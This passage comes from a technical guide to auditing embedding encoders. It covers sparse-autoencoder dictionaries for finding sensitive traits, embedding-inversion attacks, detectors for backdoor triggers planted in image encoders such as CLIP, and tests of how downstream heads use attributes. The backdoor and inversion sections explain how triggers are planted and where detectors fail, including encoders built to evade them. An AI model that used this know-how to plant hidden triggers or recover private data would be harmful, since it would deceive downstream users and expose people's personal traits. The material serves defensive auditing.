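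An SAE could have one latent for each of the four directions, with weights equal to those directions and constants of zero. For the shopper at (3, 1), the weighted sums would be 3 for dogs, −3 for cats, 1 for gardening and −1 for games. ReLU turns these into 3, 0, 1 and 0, so one latent represents the shopper's interest in dogs and another represents their interest in gardening. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). The reconstruction error is zero, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4.

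Many SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. In the same example, setting k = 1 keeps only the dog latent, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 1.

A sparser code is easier to interpret but loses more of the embedding. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the internal vectors of a film recommender. At one sparsity penalty, about 102 latents were active and the reconstruction kept 95.8% of the variance. With a penalty three times as strong, about nine were active and the reconstruction kept 67.6%. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, found the same trade-off for a text search encoder. They gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that didn't, and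 asked it to pick the odd one out. The model was right 86% of the time with 32 active latents per text and 76% with 128. But searching with the reconstructed embeddings kept 80% of the original quality with 32 active latents and 90% with 128.

No latent captures what the reconstruction û leaves out of u. An auditor who wants a readable dictionary should therefore also run the probes for named attributes on the remainder, u − û.

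### Naming the latents

After training, a latent is only a direction and a list of activations. To name one, Kozaczuk and colleagues gave a language model the histories of ten people who activated it most strongly and ten random people who didn't activate it. The model returned a short name, a one-sentence description and a confidence score. They excluded latents that scored below 0.6 from later searches.

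The names make the embeddings searchable in ordinary language, even though the encoder never trained on text. A second language model scores each named latent from 0 to 10 for its relevance to a query such as "new parents". The system keeps the latents that score at least 5 and ranks people by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. An auditor can run these queries, or read the whole list of names and mark the ones that look sensitive.

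Good names can carry a lot of information about an input. Park and colleagues showed people ten passages, along with the names and strengths of the latents active in one of them, and asked which passage the names described. People chose correctly 94% of the time.

People can also misuse the list. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that it makes it easier to infer traits such as recent life events, so a provider should protect a named dictionary at least as well as the embeddings.

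### The Amazon experiments

The first experiments used artificial shoppers because the researchers didn't know the true modes of real ones. A language model wrote purchase histories for 100,000 artificial shoppers, each with two to six of 75 modes, plus some unrelated purchases. The researchers trained a transformer recommender on these histories, averaged its final vectors into embeddings of 256 numbers, and trained an SAE with 300 latents on the embeddings. They counted a mode as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

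Two older methods served as comparisons. FastICA looks for components that vary independently. K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a person's code was their similarity to each cluster's centre.

| Test | Measure | SAE | FastICA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shoppers | Modes recovered | 73 of 75 (97%) | 59% | 52% |
| Artificial shoppers | Match with true weights (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
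| Real shoppers, life events | Lift | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 |
| Real shoppers, life events | AUROC | 0.715 | 0.713 | 0.676 |
| Film viewers, SASRec encoder | Lift | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Film viewers, SASRec encoder | Coverage | 98% | 91% | 81% |
| Film viewers, BERT4Rec encoder | Lift | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.41 |
| Film viewers, BERT4Rec encoder | Coverage | 98% | 83% | 85% |

The SAE scored higher on recovery partly because it had 300 directions to match to 75 targets, while the other two methods had 75 each. In a related test on averaged product vectors, K-means with 512 clusters recovered more modes than the SAE when the embedding had 48 numbers or fewer, but was still worse at estimating each person's weights. The artificial shoppers were built to have modes, so this experiment can't show that real shoppers do.

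The second dataset holds 1.8 million purchases by about 5,000 people in the United States, who also answered a survey about their lives. The researchers made the embeddings by compressing counts of purchases in each product category to 128 numbers. To calculate lift for an event that n people reported, they took the n people ranked highest, found the share who had reported it, and divided that by the share in the whole group. A lift of 1 means the ranking did no better than picking people at random.

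The SAE's lift of 5.30 is an average over two events, becoming a parent and moving house in 2021. About 21.5% of people had moved, so the lift for movers could not exceed 4.65, and the lift for new parents must have been at least 5.95. Since 5.2% of the group were new parents, at least three in ten of the 226 people at the top of the new-parent ranking had reported a new child. This is a serious disclosure from category counts, and it did not require training a reader on examples of new parents.

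The figure doesn't apply to life events in general. Kozaczuk and colleagues left out other events in the survey, such as divorce and changing jobs, because too few people reported them or because they didn't show up in the categories people bought. The rankings also used purchases from 2021 onwards, so they detected events that were under way or over rather than predicting them. On six ordinary interests, such as gardening and coffee, the SAE's average lift was 1.93, against 1.86 for FastICA and 1.85 for K-means.

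The third dataset, MovieLens, has a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The researchers trained two transformer encoders on it and searched for 32 audiences, such as fans of Hitchcock. The SAE ranked people no better than K-means, with differences in lift and AUROC within the range of chance. But it gave a score above zero to 98% of the people in the target audiences, compared with 81% to 85% for K-means. An auditor who used K-means to estimate how many people a feature exposes would therefore miss 15% to 19% of them. This coverage measure includes scores barely above zero, so high coverage doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

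The researchers had defined the audiences by film titles, which the naming model had also seen, so they ran a second search for 14 groups defined by age, gender and occupation, which no earlier step had used. The SAE's average AUROC was 0.58 with one encoder and 0.60 with the other, against 0.54 for a search that compared the query with the text of the titles. The embeddings contained some demographic information, but this search recovered it only weakly.

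### Random dictionaries

Several research groups doubt that SAEs find an encoder's real features. As with strong probes, part of this dispute doesn't matter for an audit. If a latent picks out new parents in new data, the representation leaks that information, whether or not the encoder represents "new parent" as a single feature. The criticisms do matter when they show that the search misses features or that a latent has been given the wrong name.

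*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. On the internal vectors of language models, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well their latents could be named, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few latents, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing the model through the latents. Convincing names for latents are therefore poor evidence that training found anything special.

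Their other experiment is more worrying for an audit. They built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the best design recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An SAE search is therefore likely to miss the features an auditor most needs to find, such as one for a rare illness or a small religious minority.

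Kozaczuk and colleagues' score of 73 out of 75 doesn't contradict this result, because fitting 75 modes into 256 numbers is a much easier problem. Nobody knows how many modes a real user embedding contains. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tried a restricted dictionary on artificial shoppers, and it did about as well as the trained SAE only when the embedding had few numbers compared with the 300 latents. They didn't run this comparison on the real data, where the SAEs had four latents for each number in the embedding. Their results on artificial shoppers suggest that training helps at that ratio, but an auditor should run the comparison on the actual embeddings.

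An auditor can also test whether the search misses rare traits by planting one. The provider writes a few hundred artificial histories with a known, rare pattern, runs them through the real encoder and mixes the outputs into the SAE's training data. If no latent picks out the artificial histories, the absence of other rare traits from the list is little evidence that the representation doesn't encode them.

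### Different latents from different runs

Training an SAE from different random weights gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a pair as shared if both the directions and the weights that set the activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. Larger dictionaries agreed less. SAEs with the penalty, like those in the Amazon study, agreed more than those with the top-k rule.

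Some of the unmatched latents could be clearly named. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated to law. An auditor who trains only one SAE will therefore miss features that a second SAE would find.

The runs may differ less than these counts suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable latents account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but together they span similar low-dimensional spaces in each run, only along different axes.

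*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests whether paired latents from different SAEs have the same effect on an image encoder. Li removed one latent's contribution inside the encoder, did the same with its partner from another SAE, and checked whether the encoder's output changed in nearly the same way. It did for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three settings, but never in 3,200 attempts per setting when the partner came from an SAE with random directions. Trained latents can therefore have something in common that random ones lack, though the proportion of matching pairs varies greatly across layers and encoders.

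The Amazon study averaged its purchase results over five training runs, and the SAE consistently beat K-means on life events across them. The study doesn't report how many individual feature names recurred. An auditor should train several SAEs and compare their lists of names. A name that appears in only one list is still worth following up, since a labelled test can show whether the embedding reveals the trait. If each new SAE adds more sensitive names, the search is far from complete.

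### Split latents and missed cases

The penalty can split one feature into several latents. In the earlier example, the shopper at (3, 1) had a penalty of 0.4 with separate latents for dogs and gardens. Suppose we add a latent that points in this shopper's direction, (0.95, 0.32). A single activation of 3.16 then gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 0.32. If many shoppers have this mixture, training will favour a latent for dog owners who garden a little, and the general dog latent will not activate for them. An auditor who uses the general dog latent to count dog owners will then count too few.

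Kozaczuk and colleagues saw the splitting in their artificial data. With the transformer encoder, the median correlation between a latent and the mode it matched best was 0.28. It rose to 0.54 after they merged latents that pointed in similar directions, though FastICA reached 0.62. They did not merge latents on the real data, but chose a penalty that kept the directions well apart.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. They gave a language model texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79% of the new texts that failed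 to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. On average, latents in wider SAEs activated on fewer of the new texts.

The gaps can be much larger in recommenders. For each film genre, Klenitskiy and colleagues found the latent that correlated best with it, then measured how often that latent was active when the genre was present. The average was 57%, with 89% for horror and 37% for drama.

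An auditor can detect the problem by counting how many people known to have the trait activate the latent. Latents that have similar directions or are activated by many of the same people are candidates for merging.

A different training method may also help. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in order and has to reconstruct the embedding from the first few alone, then from progressively longer lists. With m₁ < m₂ < … as the lengths of those lists, and û(m) as the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss becomes

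L = Σ αₘ ‖u − û(m)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the sum runs over the chosen lengths and αₘ sets the importance of each. The early latents must capture broad features, and later ones can't take over part of their work. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained one on product embeddings from Amazon's fashion catalogue and report a group of latents tied to women's products, which they found without giving the SAE any category labels. A provider could easily have left gender off a list of attributes for a product embedding.

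### Names that sound right

A feature's name is a language model's guess from a few examples, and the model's confidence is a poor check on it. When Kozaczuk and colleagues renamed one set of latents with Llama 3.3 70B, the model gave nearly all of them a confidence of about 0.92, so the 0.6 confidence filter removed nothing. With the new names, the SAE's lead over FastICA in lift on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03, so part of its apparent advantage had come from how the latents were named and selected.

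Some names describe the wrong thing. In the MovieLens data, certain latents responded to people who had watched a lot of films, whatever the films were. A model given ten heavy viewers may well describe a shared taste instead. To check, the researchers compared the people who activated a latent with others who had watched just as many films. If the two groups had the same mix of genres and periods, they relabelled the latent as a measure of heavy viewing.

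A name can also refer to information the embedding could not contain. For the purchase data, the researchers told the naming model not to mention brands or prices, because the embeddings held only category counts. Yet "premium" in their sample name, "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", seems to refer to price. An auditor can catch some of these errors by checking each name against the encoder's inputs.

For the rest, the auditor should test whether each name predicts its latent's activations. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model each latent's description and 200 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and scored how well the description identified that half. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test should include people who activate the latent only weakly, because the naming step uses only the strongest cases.

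Discarding the low-confidence latents is reasonable for a search product but risky for an audit. Kozaczuk and colleagues explain that confidence drops when the vocabulary in the examples, such as item titles and categories, doesn't cover a latent's meaning. A latent that tracks people's ethnicity or health could get a low score for this reason. The auditor should keep the low-confidence latents for a person to examine alongside any other records the provider may lawfully use.

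### When labels exist

If the auditor has labels, a simple probe usually works better than an SAE. In the Amazon study, for example, a linear probe trained on the true mode weights of the artificial shoppers matched them with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which SAEs generalised poorly or did worse than other methods on practical tasks.

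On the real purchase data, Kozaczuk and colleagues also tried using labels to choose the latents. The twenty latents that correlated best with the target purchases gave an AUROC of about 0.72, hardly better than the 0.705 from latents chosen by name alone. Choosing by name therefore loses little within a given dictionary. They didn't train an ordinary probe on the same embeddings, so the study doesn't show how much is lost by using the dictionary itself.

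It makes sense to use the SAE to suggest attributes and a probe to measure them. When a latent's name suggests a sensitive attribute, the auditor collects labels for a sample of people and tests the attribute like any other named one, including against the consumer's task label. This test also protects against false names. If a latent is wrongly named "new parents", a probe for new parents will detect either nothing or something the latent doesn't track.

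### Rebuilding the input

The other way to search is to train a decoder to turn embeddings back into inputs, which researchers call embedding inversion. The auditor trains the decoder on pairs of inputs and embeddings, then tests it on new embeddings. This method needs no list of attributes, because anything the decoder reliably gets right must have been available in the embedding.

Researchers first reconstructed inputs from their representations with images, to study what vision networks retain. With text embeddings, reconstruction became a privacy problem. In 2020 Song and Raghunathan, in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered between half and 70% of the words in a sentence from popular sentence embeddings, though not their order. In 2023 Morris and colleagues, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (tokens are words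 or parts of words). Their method generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the target embedding, and repeatedly corrects the text. They also recovered full names from clinical notes.

These attacks needed access to the encoder, or at least pairs of texts and their embeddings. Tai's map between EEG encoders similarly required recordings that both encoders had processed. In 2025 Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate embeddings from an unknown text encoder into the space of a known one without any text-embedding pairs, and then inferred attributes of the documents. Keeping the encoder secret therefore protects the data less than it once seemed to.

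*How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?* (Glytsos and McFee, 2026) uses inversion to compare audio encoders. VGGish and ConvNeXt were trained to classify sounds, CLAP to match sounds with descriptions, and EnCodec to compress audio and restore it. Training did not require the first three to keep enough detail to rebuild a recording.

The decoder was Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that normally makes music from a text description by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Glytsos and McFee replaced the text with an embedding and trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of embedding to produce the original five seconds of music. Training each copy took about 36 hours on four processors. They trained on 219,810 tracks and tested on 26,367 by other artists. They removed the vocals from all the tracks because the decoder had been trained on instrumental music.

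A decoder like this can produce convincing music from almost no information, because it has already learned what music sounds like. Glytsos and McFee therefore compared each reconstruction with all 26,367 test clips and checked whether the true source ranked first, which would happen by chance 0.004% of the time. They also ran an automatic tagger on the source and the reconstruction and counted how many of the top ten tags matched.

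| Embedding | Numbers per clip | Source ranked first | Source in top ten | Tags in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 768 to 896 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 73% |
| CLAP, one vector per clip | 512 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 75% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2,560 | 2.4% | 9.1% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | about 12,700 | 9.4% | 20.1% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept | about 89,000 | 35.2% | 53.9% | 81% |
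| EnCodec | 96,000 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 85% |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 96,000 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Even VGGish embeddings, which had the lowest success rate, could be traced to the right clip about a hundred times as often as chance. The success rate also depends heavily on which version of the embedding a provider releases. With the same ConvNeXt encoder, it nearly quadrupled when the decoder received separate values for each frequency band. Providers who don't need to supply those separate values have a good reason to average them.

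The tag figures are harder to judge because many unrelated pieces of music share popular tags, and the paper gives no figure for unrelated pairs. An auditor who looks for personal attributes in reconstructions has the same difficulty, since a decoder can fill in "married, two children" simply because it is common. As a control, the auditor can give the decoder another person's embedding and measure how often it still produces the first person's attribute.

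### Why a failed reconstruction clears nothing

The last two rows of the audio table compare two decoders on almost the same information. With its own decoder, EnCodec's embedding led to the right source every time. With the shared decoder, it did so 89.4% of the time, and the average cosine similarity to the source fell from 0.89 to 0.47. The shared decoder didn't receive one extra value that EnCodec uses for loudness, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The other encoders have no native decoder, so nobody knows how much a better decoder would improve on their figures in the table. Morris and colleagues found something similar with text, where a decoder that made a single guess did badly on the same embeddings from which repeated corrections recovered nearly everything.

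A decoder may also omit an important detail. It is trained to match the image closely overall, and a thin tube on a chest X-ray occupies few pixels, so producing a blurred image without the tube barely increases its training error. A probe trained to detect tubes could still find the tube from the same embedding.

An embedding can fully expose an attribute even when a perfect decoder can't reconstruct the input. Suppose a thousand different purchase histories, all from new parents, produce the same embedding. Nobody can tell which history was the original, but anyone who knows they all belong to new parents can be certain that the customer is one.

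## Detecting triggers planted in the encoder

Probes, SAEs and reconstructions all depend on the data an auditor feeds the encoder, and some encoders misbehave only on inputs absent from ordinary data. An attacker can tamper with an encoder so that it returns a vector of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a certain pattern, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Security researchers call the pattern a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

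Suppose the attacker picks the vector for a truck. A photograph of a ship gets a normal ship vector, but adding a white square to the photograph moves its vector close to the truck's. If a consumer trains a head on clean images, the head will still label the marked ship a truck. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced this attack on encoders that learn from unlabelled images. Heads for several tasks inherited the backdoor from one encoder and kept their accuracy on ordinary images. The attack also worked on a Google image encoder and on OpenAI's CLIP, which places images and captions in the same vector space.

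A probe trained on ordinary photographs would reveal nothing wrong with this encoder, because it never receives a marked photograph. Even if the data included a few marked photographs, their vectors would resemble those of real trucks, so an SAE could represent them with its usual truck latents.

Somebody can plant a trigger by altering the weights before release or by slipping altered examples into the training data. A trigger can also arise by accident, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, and in a popular CLIP-style model from the OpenCLIP project.

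### Why scanning the heads can miss it

A consumer might scan its own head with existing tools for finding backdoors in ordinary classifiers. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They trained three heads on an encoder whose backdoor target was a picture of the digit one from a collection of house numbers, then scanned each head with two tools, Neural Cleanse and ABS.

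Neural Cleanse and ABS both flagged the head that read house numbers. Neural Cleanse scored it 2.18, just above its alarm threshold of 2. Neither tool flagged the other two heads, which recognised everyday objects and traffic signs and had no class for the attacker's target. Neural Cleanse scored those 1.23 and 1.49. Two of the three consumers would therefore have cleared an encoder that was dangerous to the third. Some consumers have no head to scan, because they use CLIP to compare an image's vector directly with the vectors of candidate captions.

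### Searching the encoder for a trigger

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, examines the encoder itself and doesn't require the auditor to know the target. It relies on a tampered encoder producing nearly identical vectors for images that contain the trigger. On 1,024 random images, the average cosine similarity between vectors was about 0.22 for a clean encoder and 0.24 for a tampered one. Adding the trigger to every image raised this to 0.29 for the clean encoder and 0.99 for the tampered one.

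The auditor doesn't have the real trigger, so DECREE searches for a pattern with the same effect. It starts with a random pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces (0 for none, 1 for all of it). Each image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t

The search adjusts m and t to minimize the total of m while keeping the average similarity between the altered images' vectors above 0.99. A pattern that covers the whole picture makes all images identical, so any encoder returns identical vectors for them. A small pattern should make the vectors this similar only if the encoder has been tampered with. DECREE therefore reports a backdoor if the pattern covers less than about a tenth of the image. In one test, the real trigger covered 9.8% of the image, but the search found a pattern covering 3.7% that worked as well, apparently because the encoder had learned only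 part of the trigger.

DECREE needs the encoder's weights because its search calculates how each small change to the pattern would move the vectors. It also needs some images, but 50 were enough in one test, and they don't have to come from the encoder's training data. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 tampered ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions rather than one image. Using a set of captions spreads the vectors of marked images more widely.

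These rates are excellent, but the test set favoured the detector. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only tampered encoders whose trigger worked at least 99% of the time. In separate tests, DECREE missed an attack that rarely succeeded and another whose trigger was spread across the whole image. It also missed encoders that the researchers built to evade it, although the trigger in those encoders worked only 70% of the time. All 444 encoders were ResNets, an older type of image network, so the rates may not hold for transformers.

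The search also requires an input that can change in tiny steps, as pixel values can, so Feng and colleagues don't handle triggers made of words. A history of clicks or purchases, like text, is a list of separate items, so a provider of user embeddings can't apply DECREE without modifying it.

Later work has adapted the search to CLIP. A classifier has a fixed list of labels to try as targets, whereas a backdoor in CLIP can tie a visual trigger to any text. *InverTune* (2025) therefore searches for a pattern using both the image vectors and their match with captions. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) looks for backdoors introduced when somebody adapts CLIP to a task by training its text prompts. It uses images unrelated to the task to reconstruct a pattern for each class and decide whether the adapted model has a backdoor. The paper argues that existing scans would miss such a backdoor, partly because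 some of them assume that the encoder was tampered with. If this is right, a clean scan of the original CLIP doesn't show that versions adapted by others are free of backdoors.

### Checking one input at a time

Most of the recent detectors test whether a particular input carries a trigger. They don't need the encoder's weights, but somebody has to run them on every input that matters.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 256 squares and masks them in random order, getting a new vector from the encoder at each stage and stopping when three quarters are masked. The vector of a clean image changes gradually, while the vector of an image containing a trigger hardly changes until the masks cover enough of the trigger to stop it working, and then jumps. A clustering program groups the vectors, and the detector raises an alarm if there is more than one group. The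 user needs only the image and permission to send altered copies of it to the encoder.

Another approach is to rebuild the image from its vector. If a photograph of a ship comes back as a truck, something is wrong with the vector. *DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder to do this and is meant for people who have downloaded an encoder and know nothing about its training. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, use a pretrained image generator instead. They compare the original with the reconstruction through a second encoder, DINOv2, which helps because two pictures of the same thing can differ in nearly every pixel.

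*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the suspect encoder's vector for an image fits with the vectors that trusted encoders from other sources produce for the same image. Independently trained encoders tend to place the same images close together, so a small network can learn to recognize which combinations of vectors belong to one image. It trains on matching combinations from clean images and mismatched ones from different images. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder produce a truck vector for a ship, the network should detect a mismatch with the trusted encoders' ship vectors. A second version of the network repairs the suspect vector using the trusted ones.

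| Detector | Access needed | Encoders tested | Triggers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Weights and some images | ResNets, including CLIP versions | 99% of tampered encoders | 2% of clean encoders |
| BackdoorIDS | The input and repeated queries | Two ResNets, two CLIP versions, LLaVA-1.5 | 83% to 97% of marked images | 17% to 28% of clean images |
| DeDe, as tested by the BackdoorIDS team | The input, its vector and other images with their vectors | The same five | 7% to 89% | 19% to 30% |
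| DEFUSE | The input, its vector and other images with their vectors | ResNet-18, CLIP | 76% to 98% | about 8% to 23% |
| Platonic Defense | The same, plus trusted encoders | DINO, CLIP | Repair cut the attack's success from 99% to 3% (DINO) and 0% (CLIP) | Accuracy on clean images rose slightly (DINO) |

The false-alarm figures for DEFUSE are estimates based on the precision reported in the paper, which is the share of alarms that were correct. They assume that half the test images carried triggers, as the scores of the weakest detectors suggest. The paper also reports that DECREE found only 0.1% of the images with triggers for some attacks. That result comes from using DECREE to judge single images, which it was not designed to do, so it doesn't contradict the 99% in the table.

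BackdoorIDS failed on CLIP when the images had undergone heavy JPEG compression. DeDe did worst on the most complex images. The Platonic Defense depends on its trusted encoders. In a test with four of them, the attack failed when it also affected just one, unless that one was SigLIP2, in which case it succeeded 26% of the time. When it affected two, its success rate ranged from 0% to 78%, and when it affected all four, it always succeeded.

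### False alarms when triggers are rare

A false-alarm rate of 20% is a serious problem for a check that runs on every input. In one BackdoorIDS test, where 5% of the images carried a trigger, the detector raised 2,661 alarms and only 523 were correct. Real traffic would probably contain far fewer triggers. If 100 images in a million carried one, then at the rates for one CLIP version (95.84% found, 25.76% false alarms), the detector would catch about 96 triggered images and raise about 257,600 false alarms.

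The DEFUSE paper tested a milder version of this problem, in which 1% of the data carried triggers and each detector could discard at most 10% of it. DEFUSE still worked against one early attack on CLIP, but detection failed for almost every other combination of detector and attack.

These detectors are therefore better suited to investigating suspicious inputs than to screening all inputs. A false alarm from an encoder scan does less harm, because it leads to one extra investigation of the encoder instead of thousands of rejected users or patients.

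### What a consumer with only vectors can establish

Suppose a consumer receives 10,000 vectors and never sees the photographs behind them. If none of the photographs carried the trigger, a carefully tampered encoder will have produced almost the same vectors as a clean one, so no calculation on those vectors can reveal the backdoor. If one photograph of a ship did carry the trigger, its vector looks like a truck's, and the consumer can't tell it from a real truck's without seeing the photograph.

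Some attacks leave traces in the vectors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that the altered examples in CLIP's training data had unusually isolated vectors. One of their tests measures the distance from a vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, divides it by the distance from each of its k nearest neighbours to that neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour, and averages the results. If the distance is 0.6 for the suspect vector and 0.2 for all its neighbours, the score is 3, whereas a typical vector scores about 1. The calculation needs only the vectors, and the researchers could use tests of this kind to check a dataset of millions of images in 15 minutes on four processors.

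However, the method is meant for a developer who controls the training and has the data, and it transfers poorly. In the DEFUSE comparison, an outlier test of this kind found 92% of marked images for the early attack on CLIP, but 48% to 52% for three of the other six attacks, about what guessing would achieve.

A consumer can also look for the opposite sign, a tight cluster of nearly identical vectors. If its own records show that the people in the cluster have nothing in common, it has good reason to ask the provider to examine the inputs. But ordinary duplicates can also produce such a cluster, and the check will miss a trigger that appears in only one input. Neither this check nor the previous one can show that the encoder has no planted trigger.

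A consumer that also holds the inputs can use DEFUSE or the Platonic Defense if it has enough pairs of inputs and vectors, even if the provider never lets it query the encoder. The published tests cover only images, and the Platonic Defense needs independent encoders that accept the same kind of input. Such encoders exist for photographs, but a consumer is unlikely to find one for a platform's private click histories. If the provider does accept queries, the consumer can use BackdoorIDS on images. DECREE requires the encoder's weights, which normally only the provider has when it supplies precomputed vectors.

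### What signatures and provenance records add

A provider can sign a model file by computing a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether somebody has swapped or altered the weights since the provider signed the file.

The signature doesn't prove anything about what happened before the model was signed. It is still valid if the training data contained altered examples or the provider started from an encoder that had already been tampered with. A signature on the backdoored OpenCLIP model would also have been valid.

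A provenance record covers part of an encoder's history, listing where the starting weights and training data came from, which code ran and who could change the result. An auditor can use it to decide what to scan and, if a trigger turns up later, to find every encoder that shares the bad source. The record is only as reliable as the people and systems that wrote it, and even a complete one can list a dataset that nobody recognised as poisoned.

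A consumer who receives only vectors has no model file to check. The provider can sign each batch of vectors together with the encoder's hash and latest trigger scan result. The consumer can then verify that nobody altered the batch in transit and can hold the provider to a specific claim, but still has to trust that the vectors came from that encoder. An independent auditor with access to the weights can test this by recomputing a random sample of the vectors from the original inputs and comparing them with the ones the consumer received.

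## Checking whether downstream systems use a feature

Probes, dictionaries and trigger scans examine the encoder and its vectors. To learn how a consumer's head uses the information in them, the auditor has to run the head, or train similar ones, and measure how the outputs change.

### Why a head may ignore an attribute

Suppose a probe shows that patients' sex varies along a direction v of length 1, and a linear head has weights w. The head's sensitivity to that direction is w · v, the sum of each weight times the matching entry of v. If w · v is zero, moving an embedding along v doesn't change the head's score, even if a probe can predict sex perfectly from the embedding's position along v.

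Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the consumer's task. If sex doesn't help predict the label beyond what the rest of the embedding provides, moving w · v away from zero won't reduce those errors. But if most of the women in the training data came from a ward with many positive cases, a larger w · v would reduce the training error, and the head would probably use sex.

Large systems are harder to judge. The Meta rankers that Zheng and colleagues describe have more than 20,000 input features. A ranker may get a user's age from another input and ignore the age information in the embedding. Deleting age from the embedding would then not change the ranker's output, even though the ranker uses age.

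### Comparing errors across groups

The simplest test requires only the head's outputs, the true labels and each person's value of the attribute. The auditor applies the consumer's threshold and compares error rates between groups. Askari and Golnari chose thresholds on validation patients, then calculated how often their heads predicted "No Finding" for test patients who had a finding. They subtracted the largest group's rate from each other group's rate and calculated bootstrap intervals for the differences.

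The auditor should also calculate the AUROC within each group. Head B in the invented two-hospital example has an AUROC of 1.0 within each hospital, yet at the higher threshold it makes errors only on South's patients. When groups have equal AUROCs but unequal error rates, the head ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall.

A difference in errors suggests but doesn't prove that the head uses the attribute. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* cites a study in which classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse on images without a chest drain. The classifiers could be partly detecting the drain, but doctors may also leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see.

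A head can use an attribute and still have equal error rates across groups. For example, it might identify a hospital's scanner and correct for its darker images, which would make the error rates more equal. Some uses of an attribute are harmless or helpful, so the auditor has to find out what the head does with the attribute as well as which groups its errors affect.

### Removing or varying the attribute

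The next test changes the information and leaves everything else alone. To delete a direction v from an embedding E, the auditor subtracts the part of E that lies along it:

E′ = E − (v · E)v

Deleting the unit direction v from an embedding E changes a linear head's score by −(w · v)(v · E), where w is the head's weight vector. Suppose w · v is 0.3, and embeddings average 2 along v for women and −1 for men. Deleting the direction lowers the average woman's score by 0.6 and raises the average man's by 0.3, so the direction contributed 0.9 points to the difference between their average scores. This formula doesn't apply to a nonlinear head, so the auditor runs the head on each embedding with and without the direction.

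The auditor must decide whether to retrain the head after the deletion. Keeping the head fixed measures how the current head performs on the altered embeddings, while retraining it measures what a consumer would get by building a new head on them. Askari and Golnari retrained the heads, and the age-related gaps in missed disease shrank, so the deleted information had contributed to those gaps. But they deleted sex, race and age together, so the result doesn't prove that age alone was responsible.

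The output can also change when the system doesn't use the feature. If older patients have more heart disease, the direction for age overlaps with the direction for heart disease, so deleting the age direction also removes some of the information about heart disease. The auditor can compare patients who have the same diagnosis, and can delete random directions with the same variance as v to see how much the output changes. Deletion may also produce vectors unlike any the encoder produces, and a nonlinear head can respond erratically to them.

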